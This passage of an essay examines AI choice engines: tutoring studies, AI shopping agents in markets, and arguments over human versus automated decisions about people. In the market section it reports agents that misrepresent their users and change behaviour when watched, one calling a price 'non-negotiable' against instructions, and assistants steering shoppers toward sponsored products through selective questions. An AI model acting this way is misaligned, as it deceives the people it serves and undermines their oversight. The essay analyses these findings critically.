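An outside observer also can't easily tell whether a person is learning from an engine or giving in to it. Suppose the engine counts 100% of fuel costs, the buyer starts by counting 60%, and each purchase closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten purchases, the gap has fallen from 40 percentage points to about 4, and the buyer and the engine nearly always agree. The buyer may have stopped thinking about fuel or learned that it costs more than they had assumed. One way to find out is to remove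 the software and see how well the buyer chooses alone.

### When students lost the software

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that kind of test in mathematics lessons, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some used only their books and notes. Some also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor based on the same model, with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with correct answers and a list of common mistakes.

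For each chatbot, the table shows the average score of the students who used only books plus the chatbot's estimated effect, as a percentage of full marks.

| How students practised | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books, but 17% lower on the exam. Students using the guarded tutor scored 127% higher in practice and did about as well on the exam as students who had used no AI.

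An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks into the cause. When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students the wrong methods. But students did no worse on the exam in topics where the chatbot had made more logical errors, and their messages were mostly requests for answers. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students copied the answers and missed the practice. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others.

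This supports Mill's comparison with muscles, and McCord cites the 48% and the 17% as early evidence for his view. He leaves out the guarded tutor, which largely removed the harm. That result suggests the damage comes from software that does the work for people, and that designers can avoid it. The hints may not be the only reason for the difference, because the guarded tutor also had the right answers. It didn't improve exam scores, although its users thought they had done better.

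More recent experiments with adults point the same way. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 for most of the session, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, which included 585 people, those who lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who never had it. The gap was 17 percentage points in the earlier experiment, but the screening may have widened it, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic problems, and weak participants with an AI could pass that screen.

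In the better controlled experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Both groups had done about equally well in a test beforehand. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

Neither study shows how a choice engine would affect shoppers. Participants were tested within minutes of losing the software, on nearly the same kind of problem, whereas McCord predicts a general loss of judgment over ten years. School mathematics is also meant to teach people something, while a car buyer wants a car and may not mind forgetting how to compare engines if they won't buy another for eight years. Still, the experiments make it harder to assume that people who get good results with software could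 get them without it.

### What refusing help costs

People have limited time and attention, and choosing uses up both. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose*, Doerfler explains that Sunstein wants people to hand over some decisions to free time for other things. Suppose comparing cars takes ten hours and saves $500, or $50 an hour, while comparing toasters takes two hours and saves $6, or $3 an hour. Letting software pick the toaster makes sense, even for someone who enjoys making decisions.

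Mill's argument can allow for this, because people can exercise their judgment without making every choice themselves. McCord's warning concerns people who hand over every significant choice. Someone who stops comparing toasters might spend the time choosing a school for their child, which calls for more judgment, but it is an open question whether people would use the time they save to think about anything difficult.

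Many people want help. When the financial consultant in Save More Tomorrow approached 315 employees, 286 of them (91%) were interested. If they had refused help, they would still have faced the influence of whatever default their employer had chosen, just as a car buyer without a choice engine still faces the salesman.

McCord expects engines to widen inequality, because people who are used to thinking choices through will treat the engines as tools while others obey them. But people who find these choices hard may also lose the most money without help. In the Turkish school, both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but the gap returned when students took the exam without them.

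Software can also train people to decide better on their own. Ludwig and colleagues describe a trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. The training included a simulator that put officers in ambiguous situations, prompted them to say what they would do and pointed out errors in their thinking. Trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often, although the trial tested the whole course and not the simulator alone. Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung discuss a similar result for students in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. Two groups had the same AI tutor, but software steered one group by choosing the order of the problems to suit each student. That group scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam.

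Koralus wants AI agents in general to work more like this. He fears that large-scale nudging would stop people from learning by trying different things, and he would rather have software that helps them find the truth for themselves. A car recommendation engine could ask how long the buyer expects to keep the car and whether they would have to borrow. It could then explain that B saves $500 over five years, but that A is the better deal for anyone who would pay more than about 15% interest. The buyer could use what they learned the next time they bought a fridge or a boiler. This takes longer than accepting "Best For You", and few people would bother when buying a toaster.

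## What happens to markets when software does the buying?

Few people would mind if software chose their toaster, and one household letting it do so doesn't affect anyone else. But if millions of households do it, the software's choices become a large part of demand, and sellers will change their prices and products to suit the way it chooses. The market could then get worse for everyone, even though each buyer had a good reason to delegate, or it could get better, even for people who still do their own shopping.

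### Local knowledge and the price of tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek explains what people contribute to a market by making their own decisions. A planner who had all the relevant facts could work out the best use of every resource, but nobody has them all. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. It changes every day, and most of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics. Hayek concludes that the people who have this knowledge must make the decisions that depend on it, or at least cooperate actively in them.

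They also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and they learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin or switch to substitutes. Most of them never find out why tin became scarce, and they don't need to, as long as the few people who know the cause act on it.

A shopping agent acts for its owner, and the optimistic view is that it passes on what its owner knows. Someone who tells an agent that the vacuum cleaner must be quiet because the baby naps at one o'clock has cooperated in the decision, much as Hayek requires. The agent might also infer preferences its owner hasn't stated. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), imagine one that detects that a house hunter keeps choosing homes with large windows near parks. Hayek didn't think people had to deliberate over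 everything. He quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them.

The pessimistic view is that the agent replaces its owner's knowledge with a guess, or prevents the owner from acquiring that knowledge. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent interviewed an employee for less than ten minutes and later bought him a snowboard of exactly the model he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but lacked the information that he didn't need another snowboard, which is the kind of fact Hayek had in mind.

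People also learn what they like by looking at products and trying them, and other buyers may benefit from what they learn. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a market in which each buyer's inspection of a product can inform later buyers, and finds that the benefit depends on what the platform observes and shares. If an agent asks a seller forty questions in private and then rejects the product, nobody else may learn why.

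Each view seems right about some purchases. Most people already know what they want from printer paper, so they lose very little by letting an agent choose it. Someone buying a first guitar may not know whether they prefer a wide neck until they have held one, so an agent couldn't learn this by asking them beforehand.

### Why agents could make markets work better

Shahidi and colleagues base their case for delegation on transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding a seller, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Suppose checking one more shop takes someone 20 minutes, which they value at $10, and saves them $4 on average. They won't bother, so a shop that knows this can charge a little more than its rivals. If an agent can make the same check for five cents, the shop has to lower its price or lose the sale.

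Agents could also bargain where people wouldn't think it worth the trouble. An agent can negotiate with many landlords at once, and it could start in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and companies profit from this. An agent that correctly predicted its owner's usage would make such contracts less profitable. Producers would then have more reason to make what people want rather than what advertising can persuade them to buy.

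Shahidi and colleagues don't promise that all this will happen. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected easy comparison to remove them. Sellers may respond to agents by making their prices more confusing. Agents can also interfere with each other, as when job seekers use AI to send so many applications that employers can't find the right candidate.

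Lower search costs don't necessarily help every buyer. In the mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an AI agent sometimes leads sellers to lower all the prices on a platform, which leaves no buyer worse off. Under other conditions, one price falls and another rises, and some people who keep buying the product whose price rose are worse off.

### What agents bought in experiments

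Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to see how well agents shop. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent for each. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, collect offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

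gain = V × F − P,

where V is what the meal is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the restaurant has everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price of the dishes. If a meal costs $20 on average, V is $40, so an agent that finds the right meal for $18 gains its customer $22. An agent that pays $15 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses the whole $15.

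When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, though the main commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the list of search results grew from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

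One likely reason is that the agents seldom waited to compare offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. Later offers may be no better, but an agent can't compare them without waiting. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from cooking better food.

To test how AI agents choose products, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and repeatedly shuffled the positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that if all eight products were identical, the one at the bottom right would get 4.5% of sales and the one in the second column of the top row about 27%. Telling the agents to ignore position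 made little difference.

Labels had a large effect too. When the shop marked a product "Overall Pick", agents that would otherwise have chosen it 10% of the time chose it 20% to 43% of the time, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label reduced the figure from 10% to 8% or 9%. Agents may therefore be somewhat biased against advertising, but the platform that awards the badge can still steer them, and so can sellers. After another AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, that product's share of sales rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, and in one case by nearly 24.

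Human shoppers also favour the top of a list, and Allouah and colleagues didn't compare the agents with people. Their results show that agents aren't neutral, but not that they shop worse than their owners would. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several identical products. The preference for early positions may be harder to remove, since *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, found it in AI shoppers again.

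Clear instructions help with some things. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose among several Amazon sellers of the same product. It picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time with no guidance and 70% of the time when told to put price first.

### When agents all buy the same thing

Allouah and colleagues also found that agents sometimes concentrated their purchases on a few products. In the stapler test, the agents never chose some brands. This matters for Hayek's argument because producers learn what people want from sales. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer stapler A and 40 prefer B. If every agent buys what the typical person likes, A gets all 100 sales, and B's maker may stop producing a stapler that 40 people wanted.

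The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers told the agents to shop for "a typical person" with no particular requirements. Real owners differ, and an agent that knew how they differed could act on it. But many people will give their agents short instructions, and the agents will have to guess the rest. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of the research, notes that different companies' models learn from largely the same data, which is a reason to expect their agents to make similar guesses. The early evidence it cites also suggests that agents' choices vary less than people's.

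A software update can change demand even when buyers haven't learned anything new. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and sales moved between products. A manufacturer seeing this might assume that customers' tastes had changed. It would be as if the price of tin in Hayek's example had jumped without any change in the supply of tin or the uses for it.

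### What a weaker agent costs its owner

The snowboard came from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other versions, in which the agents made deals but no goods changed hands. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

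Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly a fifth of a typical item's price. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The participants were volunteers from a single company, so the dollar amounts may not apply elsewhere. The failure to notice is more worrying, because competition removes bad products only if customers can tell they are bad. *The Automated but Risky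 Game* (2025) also concludes that differences in ability between agents lead to unequal deals, and warns that people who can afford better models may get better deals.

When users take part in a negotiation, their agents behave differently, though not always better. In the experiments in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents made an average of 5.0 offers with a user present and 2.9 without one. With a user present, they also opened more aggressively and misrepresented their users more often. One user described a price as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent then told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

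### Whose agent is it?

In these experiments the agents worked for their owners, who lost money only because the agents made mistakes or bargained badly. But a very capable agent may be working for somebody else. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that people bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform supplies to its customers as a bowling alley supplies shoes. The platform's agent needs no setup and has better information about the platform's stock, but it may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell and ignore cheaper offers on other sites.

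Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, an agent of this kind, had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, some American customers could order through it by text message, and Amazon hadn't said whether the agent's replies would include advertising, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026).

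A commission can lead an agent to make the wrong choice even when it serves its user quite well. Suppose an agent is choosing between two vacuum cleaners whose makers pay the agent's company a share of the price.

| | Vacuum A | Vacuum B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the user | $200 | $190 |
| Price | $150 | $160 |
| User's gain | $50 | $30 |
| Commission | $3 (2%) | $24 (15%) |
| User's gain plus commission | $53 | $54 |

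An agent that considers only the user's gain picks A. An agent that values a dollar of commission as much as a dollar of the user's gain picks B, which costs the user $20 and earns the company an extra $21. More generally, if the agent gives commission a weight of w, it picks B when

30 + 24w > 50 + 3w,

which means when w is more than about 0.95. If A were worth $300 to the user, w would have to be more than 5.7. Commissions therefore change close choices first, and these are also the ones where the user is least likely to notice. B is a decent vacuum cleaner and costs only $10 more.

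If the makers all paid the same flat fee instead, the agent would have no reason to prefer B, although it would still have a reason to recommend buying something. A user who paid for the agent directly would avoid this problem, but Shahidi and colleagues think companies may offer agents for free and earn money from advertising.

Checking an agent's final recommendation won't always reveal a bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that steers people through the questions it asks. If the sponsored vacuum is the quieter one, the assistant asks how much noise matters and never mentions weight. The user answers truthfully, and a recommender that doesn't know about the sponsorship picks that vacuum because it fits the answers. The study used simulated shoppers, so it doesn't establish how often this would work on real ones, but it does show that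 an inspector would have to look at the whole conversation.

A conversation also makes advertising harder to avoid. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that shoppers can scroll past or block an ordinary advertisement because it is separate from the rest of the page. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests separating advice from selling. An assistant that advises buyers should be willing to say that nothing available meets their needs, and a merchant that wants to persuade them should use its own agent and disclose that it is there to sell. This seems a good rule, because people who know they are talking to a salesman can allow for his interests.

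### Personalized prices

Shops that charge everyone the same price protect careless buyers without meaning to. Suppose 100 people want headphones that cost a shop $40 a pair. Sixty have agents that will go elsewhere if the price is above $50, and the other forty would pay $60 without checking. At $60 the shop sells 40 pairs and makes $800. At $50 it sells 100 pairs and makes $1,000, so it charges $50, and the forty benefit from other people's agents.

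If the shop can tell the two groups apart, it can charge the first group $50 and the second $60, and make $1,400 ($600 + $800). Careful shoppers then no longer protect anyone else from higher prices.

Personalized pricing can still help some buyers. A student who would pay only $45 gets no headphones at $50, but the shop could charge that student $45 and still earn $5. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), the law professor Oren Bar-Gill and Sunstein argue that the effects of personalized pricing depend largely on how well buyers understand what they are buying. When buyers are well informed and rational, charging each person according to what the product is worth to them can be efficient and may help poorer people. When buyers lack information or have biases, the seller can charge them for their mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that the headphones cancel noise might pay $60 for a pair that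 is worth only $35 to them. An algorithm that detects this mistake can raise the price only for the people who make it.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein want companies to disclose how such algorithms work, and regulators to act against those that exploit ignorance or bias. A loyal agent could also help by warning the buyer that the headphones don't cancel noise. Unsophisticated buyers therefore have the most to gain from a good agent, but they may also be the least able to judge whether an agent is good. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold some information from sellers, because a seller who learns that a buyer would pay $60 has little reason to offer $50.

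### Can a shop turn an agent away?

Even an agent that serves only its user can't compare shops that block it. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the law firm Jones Day's account of the dispute, reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of suppressing a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken computer-access laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop and by sending private user data to its own servers.

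On August 4, an appeals court lifted the ban. The court held that when people send an agent to Amazon, they, not Perplexity, are accessing its computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". In September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

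The ruling was about a temporary ban under computer-access laws and didn't establish that shops must serve every agent. By the end of October, Amazon had blocked Muse, an AI from Meta. Constantin reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside shopping agents were still not great or any more convenient.

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, see a case both for and against letting platforms block shopping agents. Platforms pay to collect product data and keep it accurate, and agents use it without sharing the cost. But platforms can also block agents to prevent competition. Platforms could recover the cost by charging agents a fee, and Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI systems that collect their pages. A platform might still have good reason to block an agent that mishandles customers' data. Blocking one for recommending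 a cheaper shop is harder to justify, since a loyal agent should do that.

### Where a market still needs people to choose

Buyers can push prices down even when software chooses for them. A seller who charges too much loses the sale whether a person or a software agent turns down the offer, and when everyone is charged the same price, not every buyer has to be ready to leave. Software agents can also do the bargaining, as long as neither side's agent is much weaker than the other's.

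Telling producers what people want is harder to delegate. An agent can do it when its owner already knows what they want and has told it, and markets can then serve consumer sovereignty as well as before. When people don't yet know, somebody has to try the guitar or taste the new cheese. Hayek's tin example suggests that not everyone has to do this. If some people keep exploring and the rest can learn from them, the rest can delegate with little harm to the market, though they may miss the pleasure of discovering something themselves.

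People also have to decide how much an agent may do without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a safeguard in which a second model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If these don't justify the purchase, the agent has to ask for confirmation. This check might have caught the second snowboard if the employee had mentioned the first.

Project Deal found that owners can't easily judge an agent by how satisfied they feel. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish each agent's tendencies, such as which positions on a page it favours and how it responds to price. People could then choose an agent on better evidence, and switch if a new version was worse. They also need other sellers to choose from. An agent has little leverage when it bargains for a household with only one internet provider, because the provider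 knows the household can't leave.

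## Does dignity require that a human decide about a person?

A household that stops trusting its shopping agent can switch to another or do its own shopping. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance, had no such choice. An automated background check gathered data about her from the web and wrongly flagged her, and she didn't get the assistance. The mistake was found only because one person made the effort to check the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) retells her story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and finds it plainly troubling.

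Better data would have fixed Taylor's case. But many people think that letting a program decide about someone can wrong them even when the data is accurate, because they believe human dignity requires that another person decide.

### Two senses of dignity

Dignity can mean respect for someone as a chooser. Sunstein uses this sense when he writes that choice engines can respect buyers' dignity, since a buyer can always say no. A company fails to show this respect if it deceives people or buys things for them without permission. It can still respect someone as a chooser while buying things for them if they have freely given permission.

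Dignity can also mean respect for a person whose case someone else decides. The decision about Taylor's housing was never hers to delegate, but she could still expect the housing authority to consider her own circumstances, give her its reasons and listen to her reply. Letting applicants choose between an official and a program would respect their ability to choose, but it wouldn't show that those who chose the program were treated properly.

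Huq distrusts the word "dignity" unless somebody explains what it requires. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses, and quotes the philosopher Schopenhauer, who thought it a favourite of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists". He also argues that because people design and train every program, a right to *some* human involvement would be met automatically, so a meaningful right has to require that a person look at the case after the program has dealt with it. He considers basing such a right on accuracy, on the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, on the quality of the government's own reasoning, or on the effects on society, and thinks none of them is enough.

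Four arguments explain what a human decision-maker might owe to the person being judged.

### Judging each person as an individual

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide what he calls individual justice. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each person deserves a decision on the merits of their own case, without generalization from earlier cases.
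2. A program decides by generalizing from earlier cases.
3. A human can consider a case on its own merits.
4. Individual justice therefore requires a human.

Computer scientists use a similar phrase, "individual fairness", for the rule that a program should treat similar people similarly. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, explains that individual justice contradicts this rule because it treats every person as unique. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related complaint about courts. The law traditionally tried to know a defendant by carefully evaluating that person, whereas a predictive program relies on what is true of a population.

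Huq replies that people generalize too, and that designers can give a program any individual facts that are reasonably available. He also sees nothing wrong with generalizing when the aim is to predict. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations on the basis of evidence about whole populations, so he doesn't see why similar evidence should be unacceptable in bail decisions.

He takes the argument more seriously when the question is what someone has already done. Adapting an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, he imagines a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out, but believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it because she can see it. If the screen was another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Her belief depended on the screen's actual colour in a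 way that the owner's didn't.

A court that fined a driver because nine in ten drivers on that road break the speed limit would be in the owner's position. Drivers would also have no reason to slow down, since the court would fine them anyway. Huq thinks this loss of deterrence matters less than it seems, because deterrence is the government's concern rather than the driver's, and because governments mostly use such software for predictions. But a careful driver surely has a complaint too, because they did nothing wrong and could not have avoided the fine.

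A speed camera resolves that complaint without human judgment because it measures the driver's own car. This part of the argument therefore concerns which evidence a court should use and leaves open who should weigh it. The rest depends on premise 3, and judges who see hundreds of cases can hardly avoid comparing them. Binns himself recognizes that individual justice conflicts with consistency and that institutions may distribute human attention unevenly. If officials review only the cases a program marks as uncertain, everyone else is still judged by a generalization.

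### Answering with reasons

Another argument concerns what happens when the person asks why:

1. An institution that uses its power over someone owes them reasons that they can understand and dispute.
2. Giving reasons in this sense includes taking responsibility for them and changing the decision if they turn out to be bad.
3. A program can produce an explanation but can't take responsibility for it.
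4. A person must therefore stand behind the decision.

Huq doubts that governments accept premise 1. Police stop people in the street without a written explanation, the Supreme Court declines cases without saying why, and legislatures pass life-changing laws without justifying them. He adds that a program does have reasons behind it, because its designers chose its purpose and the facts it uses. They made those choices before anyone's case came up, which makes it harder for an official to invent a reason afterwards.

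Huq's examples are weaker than they look. As he notes, American law doesn't let police stop someone on a hunch, so an officer must be able to give a reason if the person challenges the stop. When the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has usually explained its decision already. The designers' reasons also don't help Taylor much. They might explain why a housing authority considers an applicant's past, but not why it should turn her down because of an error in the data.

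However, the conclusion is only that someone must be answerable for the decision. A program could decide first, as long as an official with the authority to reverse its decision would answer for the result.

Huq objects to this kind of review as well, because the reviewer may do more harm than good, as the bail research shows. His own example is American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow binding guidelines, which he compares to a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

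Huq would object even if review were limited to people the program turned down. For every Catherine Taylor who deserves the benefit, he imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" who doesn't but appeals anyway with a convincing story. If an Elizabeth succeeds, a family in greater need may lose its place. People with more money or education may also be more likely to appeal. He would rather spend the money on testing and improving the program, which would help everyone it assesses.

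This argument seems right about appeals that ask an official to reconsider the whole case, but it is less convincing about appeals that ask someone to correct a fact. A reviewer can check whether a record belongs to Catherine Taylor by comparing dates of birth, which takes little judgment and gives someone like Elizabeth few chances to cheat. Improving the program might spare future applicants the same error, but it wouldn't give Catherine her housing. She has a strong claim to have someone correct the mistake, but a much weaker claim to have an official decide her case from the start.

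### A judge who could be the defendant

Neither of these arguments shows that a machine should never decide first. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, try to establish that for at least some decisions:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way.
2. A machine can never be in the defendant's position.
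3. A machine should therefore not judge people, even if it does so more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. They think a verdict is an act of self-government because the jurors could one day be in the defendant's place. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. Their argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so it would still apply if machines improved.

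Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that a judge's ability to swap places with the person being judged matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. For example, knowing that they could be judged themselves may keep human judges from being cruel or careless, but a machine gains nothing from cruelty and doesn't get tired. On this view, being able to swap places could be essential for human judges but unnecessary for AI ones.

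The reply works against anyone who values the requirement only for its results. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that the requirement also expresses equality between citizens, which a machine can't do however well it performs. But that equality is rather limited in many courts and offices. An official with a secure salary may never need housing assistance, and a judge may have little in common with the people asking for bail. Legislators who approve a bail formula would also be subject to it if the police arrested them, although none of them would have to look at a particular defendant and decide.

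The argument therefore supports juries better than it supports officials in general. It is strongest when citizens judge one another's guilt, and very weak when a clerk checks whether an applicant's income is below a limit.

### Mercy and recognition

In a later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that judges who could be in the defendant's place are more likely to show mercy. Their argument has a simple form:

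1. A humane legal system has to leave room for mercy.
2. Nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.
3. A humane legal system therefore needs human judgment.

One way to defend premise 2 is to define mercy as choosing, after considering a person, to spare them a punishment they deserve. A programmer could easily make a program reduce one sentence in ten at random, but that program wouldn't have considered anyone. A program that reduces the sentence of every defendant with young children is just applying a more lenient rule.

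Huq answers that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy can't be the basis of a right to a human decision. But people can have a right to ask for something without having a right to receive it. A prisoner may petition for a pardon that the governor is free to refuse, and would lose the chance of one if a machine that couldn't grant pardons replaced the governor. Huq notes, more persuasively, that a person can sometimes still reduce the consequences after a program has decided. Mercy therefore requires only that a person have the power to relent, not that a person make the original decision.

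Mercy can also be unfair. When American judges gained more freedom over sentences, the people who benefited may not have been those who most deserved it. Judges may feel more sympathy for defendants who remind them of themselves.

People may also want recognition from whoever decides about them, meaning that someone sees them and takes their situation seriously. Huq thinks human decision-makers often do the opposite. At a hearing, a powerful stranger may discuss a person's failings in public, rank the person in a few minutes, and perhaps take a dislike to them. Welfare applicants already face stigma and might prefer a machine. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

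He is right that human contact doesn't guarantee respect. But he compares a good machine with a hurried official, and part of the remedy for hurry is to give officials more time. People also differ in whether they prefer a person or a machine, so an agency that wanted to treat applicants with respect could ask them.

### A right to a better machine

Huq's other two grounds have less to do with dignity. One is accuracy. American courts promise defendants a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision in every case. Even the rule that jurors must be sure "beyond a reasonable doubt" allows some wrongful convictions. If a program makes fewer mistakes than officials, it would meet that standard better than they do. Huq worries about programs whose mistakes fall mainly on one race or sex, but thinks human decisions can have the same fault, with more mistakes overall.

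The remaining argument for requiring a human decision concerns the effect on society. Machines may give more power to governments and large companies, which have the data to use them. Human discretion may also keep the law flexible. Huq shares the concern about power but doubts that individuals can do much about it by asserting their rights one at a time. He points to online privacy, where people have the right to refuse consent but routinely give their data away for very little. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

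Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to other work. He would not let machines decide when there is nothing suitable for them to predict. For example, critics of software that rates teachers argue that no available measure captures what a teacher contributes. He also excludes decisions with an ethical element, a category that covers much of what courts do.

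Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports nearly all of this in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He points out that some claimants wait years for a decision, and he expects that many would accept an automated one. He says that customers who have used eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He predicts that people may in time demand a right to a *machine* decision.

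His examples come from commerce, where losing a dispute over a used camera means losing some money. We can infer little from them about whether people would accept a prison sentence from the same kind of system.

Huq's proposal protects people from bad systems but offers little to someone whom a good system gets wrong. He says that the main question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and that an error alone doesn't prove she suffered a legal or moral wrong. This may be true of the program's designers, who can't prevent every mistake, but it is much harder to accept when an authority learns of the mistake and does nothing.

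His exclusion of ethical decisions also depends on what he thought machines could do in 2020. Language models can now discuss moral questions at length, though this doesn't show that they answer them well. Anyone who wants to keep such decisions human will eventually need a reason that doesn't depend on machines being bad at them. The arguments from role reversal and mercy are attempts to give one.

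### Four more mistakes in every hundred

If officials get 12 of every 100 cases wrong and a machine gets 8 wrong, someone who wants to keep the officials has to justify four extra errors per 100 cases.

If the officials and the machine would misjudge the same 5 people, the officials would spare 3 others whom the machine would have misjudged, but would misjudge 7 whom it would have judged correctly. Those 7 could fairly ask what they gained from having a human decide.

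One reply is that all 100 defendants gain some respect from having a human judge, including those who get the right decision. If each error means 100 days in jail for someone who should be free, the officials' four extra errors add up to 400 days, or an average of four days per defendant. On this reckoning, keeping the officials makes sense only if a typical defendant would accept four more days in jail in exchange for a human judge. If each error means ten years, the defendant would have to accept about 146 more days. That is awkward for anyone who thinks human judgment matters most when the stakes are highest, unless its value also rises with the stakes.

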